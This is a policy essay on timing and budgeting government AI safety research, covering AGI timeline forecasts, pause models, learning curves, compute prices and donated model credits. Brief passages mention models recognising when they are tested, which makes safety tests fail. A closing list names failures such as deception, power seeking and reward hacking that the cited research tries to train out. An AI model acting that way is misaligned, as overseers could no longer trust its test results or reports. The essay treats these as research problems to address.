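The best timing also depends on the kind of work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord described one strong reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. People see distant dangers poorly, so they may study the wrong problem or do something that others would have done anyway. He thought that research on a specific danger could easily be worth less than a tenth as much if done now rather than later.

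Other work gains from an early start. Correcting a mistaken strategy helps more the sooner it happens, and people trained early can use their skills for more years. An hour spent bringing new people into the field could produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord also listed work that has to be done in sequence, but he was least sure of this reason because the business examples he knew suggested lead times of about two years. He recommended spending the first decade mainly on strategy, training and growth, with exceptions for research that shows whether a danger is real or makes the field respectable to academics.

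A second model by Cook and Corlouer supports a similar order. It separates lasting capacity, such as skilled people and trust, from direct work that soon goes out of date. If AGI is likely around 2040 or 2050, the funder at first uses no more than about 3% of its capacity a year on direct work. If AGI is likely around 2030, it uses 5–10%.

A ministry that followed this advice would fund doctoral places and general testing methods first, and detailed study of particular models later. But Ord was writing when expert surveys put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. A doctoral student who starts in 2027 may not finish until 2031, so the case for spending in this order is much weaker if dangerous AI could arrive by 2030.

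Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives a reason to prepare for early arrival even if it is unlikely. Only people working now can prepare for it, while many others will have time to prepare for a late arrival. He assumes that the chance of solving the problem rises with the logarithm of the total work done, so an extra unit of work is worth less when the total is larger. The value of work for early arrival, relative to work for late arrival, is then

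(pS / pL) × (nS / nL) × (rL / rS)

S means arrival soon and L means arrival later. p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be, and r is the total work done before the solution is needed. Cotton-Barratt defined "soon" as within 20 years and "later" as the following 50. Median estimates from a few colleagues gave 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3. By these estimates, work for early arrival was about three times as valuable as work for later arrival, although early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

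The result reverses if today's work attracts further work that keeps growing. In that version the ratio is 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, which favours preparing for late arrival. His colleagues' estimates also varied widely. In the first version, combining all the lowest gives a ratio of 0.12, and combining all the highest gives 153. The formula is more useful for identifying which estimate two officials disagree about than for setting the budget.

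### Three years or twenty

Current forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades. The ones below come from Ord's March 2026 Forethought article, *Broad Timelines*. They describe different kinds of AI, so the dates aren't strictly comparable.

| Forecaster | Kind of AI | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* | Matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 2030 | 2027 to after 2050 |
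| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | Learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | 2032 | Not given |
| Toby Ord | Could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the pace of science | 2038 | 3 to 100 years away |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Automates all remote work | 2045 | Not given |

In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord kept his median at 2038 but couldn't rule out arrival within nine months. A government that uses only the median of such a forecast ignores most of the information it needs.

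Suppose a ministry has £100 million to divide between January 2027 and January 2031. Results take two years, and they help only if they are ready before advanced AI arrives. Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance of arrival by January 2029 and a 63% chance by January 2033. Money spent in 2027 therefore has a 72% chance of producing results in time, and money spent in 2031 has a 37% chance. The later research would have to be almost twice as productive to make up the difference.

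Ord's forecast gives the first instalment about a 90% chance and the second about 71%. The second figure assumes that his probability rises steadily between 2031 and 2038. With these chances, later research would need to be only about 1.3 times as productive as early research.

The next table shows the best share of funding for January 2027 if knowledge rises with the square root of spending in each instalment. The productivity figures already account for early knowledge going out of date.

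| Expected arrival | Later research equally productive | 1.5 times as productive | Twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2030, with certainty | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kokotajlo's forecast | 79% | 63% | 49% |
| Ord's forecast | 62% | 42% | 29% |
| January 2047, with certainty | 50% | 31% | 20% |

Kokotajlo's forecast doesn't justify spending everything now. Its median is only about three years away, but it leaves a 37% chance that AI arrives after January 2033, in which case a second instalment could still help. A government that expects AI in twenty years also shouldn't plan as if that date were certain, because even Ord's forecast gives about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI by early 2031.

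The calculation counts only the danger when advanced AI arrives. Harm from present systems is another reason to spend early.

The expected date should also change what the ministry funds. If it expects AI in three years, most of the money should go to experienced researchers, tests of current models, better security, and methods that companies can adopt quickly. If it expects AI in twenty years, it can spend much more on doctoral training, new institutes and basic questions. It should also avoid tying long projects to today's leading companies because, as Forethought points out, both the companies and the technology could be different by 2035.

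Most governments should fund both kinds of work. Forethought recommends that they hedge more against early arrival, when people will be least prepared. Cotton-Barratt's formula supports this if "soon" means within five years. A 1 in 5 chance of arrival in that time makes pS / pL about 0.25. If today's work is still 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, preparing for early arrival is better than preparing for late arrival as long as the late case would receive more than 2.7 times as much total work. It could easily receive that much if the research field keeps growing for another decade.

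The uncertainty is also a poor reason for delay. The interview page *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists common mistakes, including treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. The uncertainty may last until AGI is almost here, when a ministry has few good options left.

### Learning before development continues

Stronger AI models may give safety researchers more useful systems to study. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines whether this justifies waiting, using a model in which a regulator can halt an AI company's progress. The regulator promises to keep the hazard at or below 0.0492 a month (a probability of about 4.8% over a month at that level) and to keep to the 12-month limit on delays to new capabilities. It must make both promises before it knows how productive safety research is.

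Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the limit, so research has to halve it nearly six times. If all the company's compute went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, and the full reduction would take 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, which is the normal 18-month takeoff plus the permitted delay. If safety research is less than about 57% as productive as assumed, no plan can keep both promises.

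Under Gan's main plan, "learn-then-replay", the company uses all its compute for safety research for 12 months and does not advance capability. It then follows its original development path a year late. Because its total compute has quadrupled by then, this path takes one eighth of its compute instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. The company keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

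Gan also considers a simpler 12-month pause, in which the compute normally used for capability research goes to safety and customers keep their share. The table shows when that pause would most reduce the chance of catastrophe, ignoring the monthly limit.

| Productivity of safety research by the end of takeoff | Knowledge that stays useful throughout takeoff | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall at the best start |
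|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Triples | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting brings a worthwhile gain only if later research is more productive and knowledge gained early loses value, and even then the gain is just 3.1 percentage points. Research productivity rises mostly near the end of takeoff, when the danger is also rising.

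Later research can't undo the risk people have already faced. At full speed, the hazard passes Gan's limit shortly after month 13, and three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months. A pause that starts later may still reduce the remaining risk, but by then the regulator has already broken its promise. From about month 16, pausing with the usual share of compute in safety makes a catastrophe more likely, because the current model is so dangerous that keeping it in use adds more risk than the new knowledge removes.

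These numbers rest on the same judgments as Gan's compute model, and a ministry that funds grants can't impose a pause. If it delays its grants until models improve, companies carry on, and people face the rising hazard without the protection that earlier research could have given. Gan's result therefore gives a ministry little reason to wait, and a strong reason to fund studies early on how much safety research reduces danger and how well the knowledge carries over to stronger models. If the regulator could rule out productivity below 100% of the assumed level, instead of below 69%, the learn-then-replay plan with the smallest loss of services would deprive customers of 4.1% of five years' services instead of 13%.

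Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes a stronger case for late safety work. Counting only the interests of people alive today, he finds that it is often best to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. His model covers when to launch AI and doesn't set a research budget, but such a pause would be of little use without researchers ready to work during it.

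### Keeping a reserve for a late warning

A government may get a few months' clear warning that very dangerous AI is close, for example from a test result or a serious incident. Cook and Corlouer call this a "fire alarm". In their model, being able to spend 10% of the funder's money in the six months after an alarm raises the measure of success by 36%, and being able to spend 20% over a year raises it by 56%. The prospect of an alarm also increases the best rate of spending beforehand.

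These gains are unreliable because they depend on the unit of money. Yearly research output is spending raised to the power 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it. If $100 million is entered as 100 (in millions), output is about 4.0 before the alarm and 1.3 after it, so spending after the alarm looks much less productive. If it is entered as 0.1 (in billions), the figures are 0.5 and 0.9, so spending after the alarm looks more productive. The model also assumes there are no false alarms.

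A simpler rule is to keep £1 in reserve if

q × a + (1 − q) × b > 1

q is the chance of a usable warning, and a is the value of £1 spent after it, compared with £1 spent now. b is the value of £1 released later if no warning comes, including the chance that AI arrives first. Suppose q is 30%, a is 2 and b is 0.8. The reserved pound is then worth £1.16. If the ministry loses unused money at the end of the year, b is zero and the reserved pound is worth only 60p. A ministry should therefore hold a cash reserve only if its legislature lets it carry the money over and later use it for ordinary research.

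Nobody has measured how much research money would achieve after a warning. People may work harder and understand the problem much better. But they may panic, and only staff inside a few secure laboratories may be able to do the most useful work. Cook and Corlouer guess that doubling research spending after an alarm would add only about 3.5% to output. This suggests that a ministry should prepare people and agreements as well as money. It can sign standby contracts, arrange security clearances, and agree with companies in advance on access to their models and compute. These steps cost little compared with a large cash reserve, and they let researchers start work in days.

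The ministry should also decide in advance what counts as a warning and who can release the money. Otherwise officials could spend much of a six-month warning arguing about whether it is real. To limit the cost of a false alarm, they could release a quarter of the reserve when a model crosses a specified test threshold and the rest once an independent team confirms the result.

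## Allowing for research that gets cheaper with experience

Governments can benefit from waiting when the same money will buy more safety research later, but why the price falls matters as much as how far it falls. Tests of AI models may become cheaper because computers improve, and a government that waits then gets the lower price without having to fund earlier tests. But if tests become cheaper because testers gain practice, someone has to pay for the expensive early tests first.

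### Wright's law

For many products, the cost of a unit tends to fall by a constant percentage each time total output to date doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, call this Wright's law, after a 1936 study of aeroplanes. Other names for it are the learning curve and the experience curve. The formula is

C(X) = C0 × (X / X0)^(−b)

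X is the number of units produced so far, C0 is the cost of a unit when that number was X0, and b measures the speed of learning. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so a 20% fall per doubling means b is about 0.32. At that rate, a safety test that costs £100,000 after 100 tests will cost £80,000 after 200, £64,000 after 400 and about £47,700 after 1,000. The cost falls more and more slowly because each doubling takes twice as many tests as the one before.

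Under Wright's law, a ministry gains only interest by holding back part of a fixed budget. In this example, the first £10 million pays for about 115 tests and the next £10 million for about 139, whether the ministry spends both sums this year or five years apart. It may as well run the tests early, when they can protect people for longer. If the price instead falls by 20% a year regardless of how many tests are run, £10 million buys 100 tests now and 125 next year, which is a reason to wait.

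### Practice, research or the passage of time

Economists distinguish between learning by doing, which comes from producing more units, and learning by searching, which comes from research on how to produce them better. A testing team learns by doing when its tenth test takes less time than its first, and by searching when it spends a month writing software that automates half the work. Costs can also fall over time even if the team learns nothing, for example because compute gets cheaper.

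These causes are hard to separate because output, research and time usually increase together. If total output grows at a steady rate, Wright's law and a simple time trend fit the data equally well. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that solar energy production grew by an average of 44% a year for 30 years. At that rate, a 20% fall in cost per doubling of output is indistinguishable from an 11% fall per year. But the two have opposite implications for government funding. If a government pays to double total output, Wright's law predicts that this will lower the cost by 20%, while the time trend predicts that it will have no effect.

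Lafond and colleagues tested both methods on 51 products and technologies and found that the two were usually about equally accurate. Wright's law can forecast better only where output has grown unevenly. Causation may also run from price to output, since a lower price attracts more buyers.

The Second World War offers a better test because the US government ordered weapons for military reasons, whatever their price. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) finds, from a large collection of wartime production data, that experience and outside technical progress contributed about equally to the fall in costs. If the same were true of a product whose cost fell by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, experience alone would lower it by only about 11%.

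### The subsidy that learning justifies

One extra test today moves every later test one place further down the curve. Next year's testers start with test 102 instead of test 101 and finish with test 201 instead of test 200. They therefore avoid the cost of the first and pay the cost of the last, which is lower. Their total saving is almost exactly the amount by which the unit cost falls during the year. Adding up the years and discounting them gives

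S = Σ [C(X at start of year t) − C(X at end of year t)] / (1 + r)^t

S is the value of the lesson from one more test. Part of it goes to the organisation that ran the test, so the subsidy should cover only the rest:

subsidy = σ × (1 − m) × S

Here m is the share of later tests that the same organisation will run, and σ is the share of the lesson that reaches everyone else. The next table assumes 100 tests a year for nine more years, a 3% discount rate, and lessons that reach everyone else in full (σ = 1).

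| Tests run so far | Cost of a test | S, the later saving from one more test | Subsidy if others run 70% of later tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | £100,000 | £48,000 | £33,600 |
| 300 | £70,200 | £22,700 | £15,900 |
| 1,000 | £47,700 | £7,800 | £5,500 |

The subsidy shrinks as the technology matures because each year's output adds less to total experience. It also falls as a share of the cost, from about a third to about a ninth. If only half of the learning rate came from experience, as in the wartime data, S after 100 tests would be at most £28,000.

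Savings that the producer keeps don't justify a subsidy, because the producer already has a reason to pay for them. Suppose a client will pay £60,000 for a test that costs £100,000. A company that expects to run all the later tests loses £40,000 now and saves £48,000 later, so it runs the test without a subsidy. A company that will run only 30% of them saves about £14,400 and turns the client away, although the test is worth £8,000 more to society than it costs. A subsidy of £33,600, the amount other testers would save, changes its decision. The company wouldn't need the subsidy if it could charge the other testers the full amount its methods save them.

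Secrecy also removes the case for a subsidy, since σ is zero if nobody else learns anything. A ministry can raise σ by requiring grant holders to publish their methods, but a company that expects rivals to copy its improvements has less reason to practise. *Unconventional Industrial Policy in the US Residential Solar Industry* makes this point about solar installers, whose incentive to expand and cut costs weakens as more of their learning spreads to others.

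A public institute that runs its own tests needs no subsidy, but it should count all of S as a benefit. After 100 tests, another test that costs £100,000 is worth running if its direct benefit exceeds £52,000.

### The evidence from solar power

Solar panels are a popular example of a learning curve. *Learning-by-Doing and the Optimal Solar Policy in California* (van Benthem, Gillingham and Sweeney, 2007) cites studies which estimate that costs fall 18–20% with each doubling of experience. It also cites a study that found a strong effect of experience, but the effect became statistically insignificant once the study controlled for a time trend.

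Van Benthem and colleagues calculated the best subsidy for home solar systems in California, where the state had just promised eleven years of support. Because panels sell on a world market, the researchers assumed that California's sales would not affect panel prices and could lower only the other costs, such as labour, marketing and management. They set the learning rate for these costs at 10% per doubling and assumed that no installer could keep the lessons to itself.

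| Year | Best subsidy per watt | California's planned subsidy per watt |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $3.23 | $3.10 |
| 2011 | $2.06 | $2.00 |
| 2016 | $0.78 | $1.35 |

For existing homes, the state's plan had a net benefit of $1.3 billion. Lower costs for later buyers contributed $1.7 billion and environmental benefits $0.2 billion, while the extra subsidies cost $0.6 billion. The net benefit therefore depended on learning. With a learning rate well below 5%, the best subsidy was close to zero.

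Faster learning didn't always justify a larger subsidy. As the assumed learning rate rose from about 8% to 25%, the best average subsidy fell from around $2 to $1 a watt because the market could sustain itself without subsidies sooner. The best subsidy was zero if natural gas prices grew by 1% a year instead of 3%, because cheap gas would have kept electricity cheap and few people would have bought solar panels even with a subsidy. A safety ministry faces a similar problem if it subsidises audits that no developer wants to buy.

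Gillingham later revisited the question with better data. In *Learning-by-Doing in Solar Photovoltaic Installations*, Bollinger and Gillingham (2023) found that learning by doing had lowered non-hardware costs by only about 12 cents a watt, and that little of the learning had spread between firms. They concluded that economic efficiency alone could hardly justify the subsidies, although environmental benefits and buyers' gains together still exceeded the programme's cost. The earlier study's result had depended most on a spillover that was assumed, and a ministry that subsidises AI audits could easily make the same mistake.

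Governments can also be too pessimistic about costs. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year. They instead forecast costs with a version of Wright's law that includes a margin of error. In tests on past data from 50 technologies, the forecast errors were about as large as the method predicted.

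But the method works for technologies that are already improving, and Way and colleagues note that the costs of the great majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Carbon capture has become no cheaper in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has sometimes become more expensive. A ministry therefore shouldn't assume a 20% learning rate for a new kind of safety work merely because solar panels had one.

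### Which safety work could follow a learning curve

A learning curve needs a unit of output that stays much the same from year to year. Some safety work has such a unit, at least roughly. The entries in this table are judgments rather than measurements.

| Work | Possible unit | What practice might improve | Who would probably keep the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous skills | One model put through a fixed set of tasks | Software, task design, interpretation of results | Everyone, if testers publish their methods |
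| Audits of safety procedures | One audit of a set scope | Checklists, interviews, use of evidence | Mostly the audit firm |
| Security reviews | One system of a given size | Recognition of common weaknesses | Mostly the reviewer, because clients want secrecy |
| An unsolved alignment problem | None | Speed of individual experiments | Depends on what researchers publish |

Nobody can count units of progress on an unsolved alignment problem. A ministry can count papers or experiments, but halving the cost of an experiment doesn't halve the cost of a solution if researchers don't yet know which experiment they need. Early alignment research may still make later research much more productive, through learning by searching. The case for funding it has to rest on that benefit or on the early protection it brings, and governments can't use the subsidy formula to calculate how much to spend.

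Tests of AI models may not get cheaper with experience, even if they can be counted. As models get better at recognising when they are being tested, a test that worked last year may need an expensive redesign. Way and colleagues describe a similar pattern in oil and gas. Drilling technology has improved enormously, but companies have used up the easily reached deposits, and prices today are close to what they were 140 years ago.

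Experience also goes out of date. Suppose testers run 100 tests a year and a fifth of their accumulated experience becomes useless each year. Useful experience then never rises above the equivalent of 500 tests, because at that level the yearly loss equals the yearly gain. In the example, the cost stops falling at about £60,000, however long the programme lasts. The subsidy would also be smaller, since later testers would benefit for less time from what is learned today.

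An annual budget alone can't show a learning curve. IFP's estimate of $13.7 million a year for running tests and monitoring AI, for example, would also need to include the number of tests and the cost of each. A ministry could collect this information from its first contracts by recording the staff hours, compute and scope of every test. It could then ask an experienced team and a new team to run the same test in the same year. Both teams would face the same prices and have the same technology, so a difference in cost would be better evidence of learning by doing than a fall in costs over time. If the new team could run the test almost as cheaply after reading the experienced team's published methods, the ministry would also know that the lessons spread between teams.

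Until it has such figures, the ministry could set a small subsidy that falls as the number of completed audits grows. It could also promise to buy a fixed number of audits, which would give firms the practice without a separate subsidy.

### Learning from more capable models

Even if people can learn to make AI safe only by working with more capable models, a ministry doesn't need to fund capability research first. Early safety money would achieve little in that case, but companies are already building stronger models with their own money. The ministry would do better to pay for safety researchers' access to each new model and to have trained people ready when it arrives.

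Capability is probably also not the only source of knowledge. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns by doing (developing or deploying a technology further) and by waiting (letting time pass at the same level). Doing is risky because the company can't undo it, while waiting delays the benefits. Some knowledge needs both. For example, a side effect may appear only after people have used a technology at a certain scale for long enough. A company that moves quickly through several levels may therefore learn less at each.

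Koh and Sanguanmoo model a company that cares too little about harm to others or gains too much from success. They find that a regulator who doesn't know how the company learns or exactly what it wants gets the best guaranteed result from an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the company may go in each period. The regulator raises the cap as evidence arrives. If the company goes slower than the cap, it does so because it expects to learn something useful, and society gains at least as much from that caution as the company does.

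The cap depends on what the regulator knows, so the regulator needs its own evidence from public testing to tell when it can safely raise the cap. In an extension of the model, waiting also gives people time to make the technology safe, which is harder at higher levels. Spending doesn't affect the speed of that work in the extension, so the model can't be used to set a budget for it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo partly concede the argument for learning by doing. They write that the 2023 call to pause training of the largest models now seems premature, because further development taught people a great deal without significant harm. Their paper is dated June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

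The strongest case for learning from experience concerns the use of AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt a risky technology gradually if it learns about the dangers over time. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that some harms become visible only when people use the technology. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of possible uses in which people have adopted AI. He compares this with "lab learning", in which researchers have a fixed chance of finding the harm regardless of adoption.

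The next table shows a worked example. Full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period and damage of 3 if AI turns out to be harmful. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first, and a lab has a 50% chance of finding a harm that exists.

| How the regulator learns | Best first-period adoption if the chance of harm is 30% | If it is 35% |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't learn | 100% | 0 |
| From adoption, which it can reverse | 100% | 100% |
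| From adoption, which it can't reverse | 59% | 46% |
| In the lab, with reversible adoption | 100% | 0 |
| In the lab, with irreversible adoption | 0 | 0 |

These results come directly from the model's payoffs, because the draft's printed cutoff for reversible adoption has a minus sign where the payoff implies a plus. In the model, if a government can reverse adoption, even a pessimistic regulator should allow full use to learn from it. If the government can't reverse adoption, partial adoption is best when use is the only source of knowledge, and waiting is best when a lab can provide that knowledge. The published version, Gans (2025), keeps the conclusion that learning from use generally favours faster adoption, especially when adoption is potentially reversible.

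Gans mainly considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a society can notice and then reduce. Learning from use is worthless if the first clear signal is an irreversible catastrophe. His model also concerns adoption, so it gives little support for public grants to make AI models more capable.

In the same example, suppose the chance of harm is 30% and adoption is irreversible. If public funding raises the lab's chance of finding a harm from 50% to 80%, the expected value of waiting for its results rises by 45%. Gans suggests improving lab research because it may be the cheapest way to learn, though he warns that labs can miss harms that depend on how people change their behaviour. For example, a lab could test whether a tutoring program gives correct answers, but not whether it leads a generation of students to stop studying.

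*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* found little benefit in delaying a pause, but that comparison leaves out both knowledge that comes with time alone and delays before researchers can use a new model. If these delays are long, a ministry has more reason to negotiate access early.

Gans also recommends public support for AI designs that the market neglects. If the leading design turns out to be harmful, it may already be so far ahead that switching is difficult or impossible. Early research on alternatives gives a regulator something to switch to, and nobody can gain experience with them quickly after the harm appears.

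## Buying computing power while its price changes

A ministry that needs a fixed amount of computing power can usually buy it for less by waiting. But much safety research studies the newest AI models, and experiments on those have become more expensive.

### Four prices that move differently

From 2023 to 2025, each dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance every year after inflation, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years (the 90% range is 1.4 to 2.3), and the price of a given amount of performance falls by a third a year. The improvement was 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch uses the peak performance on each chip's specification sheet and values Google's and Amazon's chips at about what those companies pay for them, so a ministry would probably get less for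 its money. An older Epoch series, which includes the cost of the server around each chip, shows an improvement of about 30% a year.

Many researchers pay an AI company by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, instead of buying chips. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared 21,024 list prices with models' scores on standard tests, or benchmarks. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a constant level of ability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% range of 10% to 59%. The whole fall happened in 2025, and it came from new models that were more capable but cost about the same. Excluding six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data lowers the estimate to about 29% a year, which is not clearly different from zero. Epoch AI had earlier found much faster falls, between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, by following the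 cheapest model that reached a given score.

Token prices can mislead, because newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues therefore multiplied prices by the number of tokens each model used to complete a whole benchmark. The cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, though the data for software engineering were too sparse to rule out no fall at all. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a 3-fold yearly fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. Their estimate of hardware progress ranges from 30% to 49% a year depending on the chip series they use, but this only moves the algorithmic part for science questions between 3.1- and 3.5-fold.

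A later Epoch report puts the fall at 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. The headline series tracks the cost of answering one multiple-choice science question (Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*), a much smaller task than a research project. Zhu finds no clear fall in the cost of a completed task. But Zhu's data include only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch identifies as the cheapest at some level of performance, so they can't test Epoch's result.

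These savings don't help a researcher who must study the best model available. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models are larger and reason for longer. The cost of training frontier models has also risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. On science questions, models improved only about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of the test constant. A testing office that caps its spending per test may therefore underestimate what the newest models can do for a well-funded attacker.

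| What the ministry buys | Recent change in price per year | Main doubt | Safety work that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance | Down by a third | Progress is uneven | Training and studying models whose files are public |
| Tokens from a model of fixed ability | Down 40% | No fall in early 2026 | Routine monitoring of AI systems |
| A task completed to a fixed standard | Down 80–90% | Measured on benchmarks, not research | Repeated runs of established tests on older models |
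| An experiment on a frontier model | Up 3- to 18-fold | Based on very few models | Tests of new models for dangerous skills |

A compute budget can turn out far too small or far too large if it assumes the wrong price trend. IFP's $84 million plan for CAISI implies about $5.7 million a year for compute. If all of that pays for tests on frontier models and their cost triples each year, the same number of tests will cost $51 million a year after two years. If it pays for fixed tasks whose cost falls 5-fold each year, the same tasks will cost about $230,000 a year by then.

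Shortages could also slow the fall in prices. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) says AI companies could expand quickly because factories already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year and could switch to AI, but it predicts that some of these advantages will run out. The economist Brad DeLong, in *"Agentic AI" Is a Bonfire of the Tokens*, lists factory capacity and power grids as constraints. Memory could also run short, since AI chips need a lot of fast memory to work well. Epoch's chip series ends in 2025, so it would not show a shortage that began in 2026. The flat prices Zhu reports for early 2026 are consistent with a shortage but don't show that one caused them.

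### When a calculation finishes sooner if it starts later

In 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out when an astronomer with a fixed budget should delay buying a computer. Suppose a calculation would take N years on today's machine, and the performance that the budget can buy doubles every D years. If the astronomer waits s years and then buys, the calculation finishes after

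s + N × 2^(−s/D)

Each extra month of waiting costs a month but shortens the calculation. The gain and the loss balance when the remaining calculation would take D / ln 2, or about 1.44D. A calculation that already takes less time than this should start at once. For a longer one, the best wait is

s = 1.44D × ln(N / 1.44D)

With D at 18 months, the usual figure in 1999, the threshold is 26 months. A calculation that would take 41.2 months if started immediately should wait a year, and would then finish about three months sooner. At Epoch's rate, the threshold is about two and a half years, and a four-year calculation should wait 1.2 years to finish about four months sooner.

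For a fixed task that an AI model can do, the threshold is much shorter. If the cost of the task falls F-fold a year, the threshold is 1 / ln F years, or five to eight months for the range Gundlach and colleagues report. But the rule relies on steady progress. *Simulations* (2012) warns that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. Someone who put off buying AI chips from early 2023 to mid-2024 would have gained only about 9% in performance.

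The rule also assumes that the astronomer buys one machine and uses it until the work is done. A researcher with a steady yearly budget for renting computing power can start now and move to faster chips as they appear. This always gets the work done sooner than waiting.

Safety research often has a deadline, and the aim is then to do as much as possible before it. If the deadline is T years away, a project that waits s years before buying chips completes (T − s) × 2^(s/D) years' work at today's speed, where D is the number of years it takes for the computing speed a fixed budget buys to double. Waiting therefore helps only if the deadline is more than 1.44D years away. Suppose a regulator needs evidence in two years, and the same budget will buy chips that are 50% faster a year from now. Starting now gives two years' work at today's speed, while waiting a year gives only one and a half.

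Early results can also change the plan. Suppose a laboratory wants to run eight experiments that would each take six months on today's chips. If it treats them as a single four-year calculation, it should wait 1.2 years before starting. But if the first experiment shows that the method doesn't work, the laboratory can drop the other seven. It learns this after six months if it starts now, and after about 18 months if it waits.

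### Buying, renting and long contracts

A ministry that buys chips controls who uses them and can run confidential experiments, but its chips lose value when better ones appear. At Epoch's rate, performance that costs £10 million today will cost about £2 million in four years. Renting avoids this loss, but the ministry may not get the chips it needs during a shortage. A multi-year contract guarantees supply, usually at a price that stays fixed even if the market falls.

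The next table compares the three options using invented but plausible prices. The chips cost £10 million, plus £1.5 million a year for power, space and staff. A four-year contract for the same capacity costs £4.25 million a year, and renting by the month costs £6 million in the first year. The table leaves out resale value and interest.

| Four-year cost | Rent falls by a third each year | Rent stays the same | Rent falls, but researchers need the chips only half the time |
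|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | £16m | £16m | £16m |
| Four-year contract | £17m | £17m | £17m |
| Renting by the month | £14.4m | £24m | £7.2m |

Renting is best for a new programme whose compute needs are uncertain. Buying or signing a contract makes sense for a steady workload, such as an institute's routine tests, and protects the budget if shortages keep rents high. A sensible contract would let the ministry exchange old chips for new ones and pass unused hours to universities. If accounting rules make the ministry lose unspent money at the end of the year, buying chips lets it use one year's budget to support several years of research.

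### Credits from AI companies

TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* reports that Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The credits will let the lab use powerful models without waiting for a larger budget or building a data centre.

The credits are worth as much to the public budget as the cash they replace. If the lab would otherwise have bought £40 million of access to these models, the credits save £40 million, whatever their face value. Credits can't pay salaries or buy laboratory equipment. They also don't normally give researchers a copy of the model, so researchers would need a separate agreement to study how it works inside.

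The donors also set the prices. If the price per token falls by 40% a year, £1 of unused credit buys 1.67 times as many tokens a year later. The lab loses that gain if the credits expire quickly or if the donor limits them to its newest and most expensive model.

The lab becomes more dependent on the donors as its researchers build their software and methods around the donors' models. If it spent both sums evenly over four years, it would have £25 million in cash and £50 million in credits each year. If the companies stopped donating, it would need three times as much cash to continue the same work at list prices. A company could also retire a model halfway through a study, or tighten the model's safeguards so that they block biological questions researchers need to ask.

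The lab may also discover that a donor's model could help someone make a pathogen. It would then have to report the danger even though the donor companies together supply two thirds of its resources, counting credits at face value. The government can reduce this conflict by securing the right to publish, a long notice period before any withdrawal, and continued access after an unfavourable finding. It should also keep enough cash to repeat important experiments on a rival's model or on one it can run itself. If it can't get these terms, it should avoid planning essential work around the credits.

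### Research done by AI models

AI models can now do some safety research, so compute can replace some staff work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to train bad behaviour out of smaller models. Kirchner works at Anthropic, and Chen was in its fellowship programme.

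They chose ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure:

- deception
- sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief)
- jailbreaks (harmful answers to disguised requests)
- prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document)
- power seeking
- hallucination (claims that a source doesn't support)
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants)
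- concealing uncertainty

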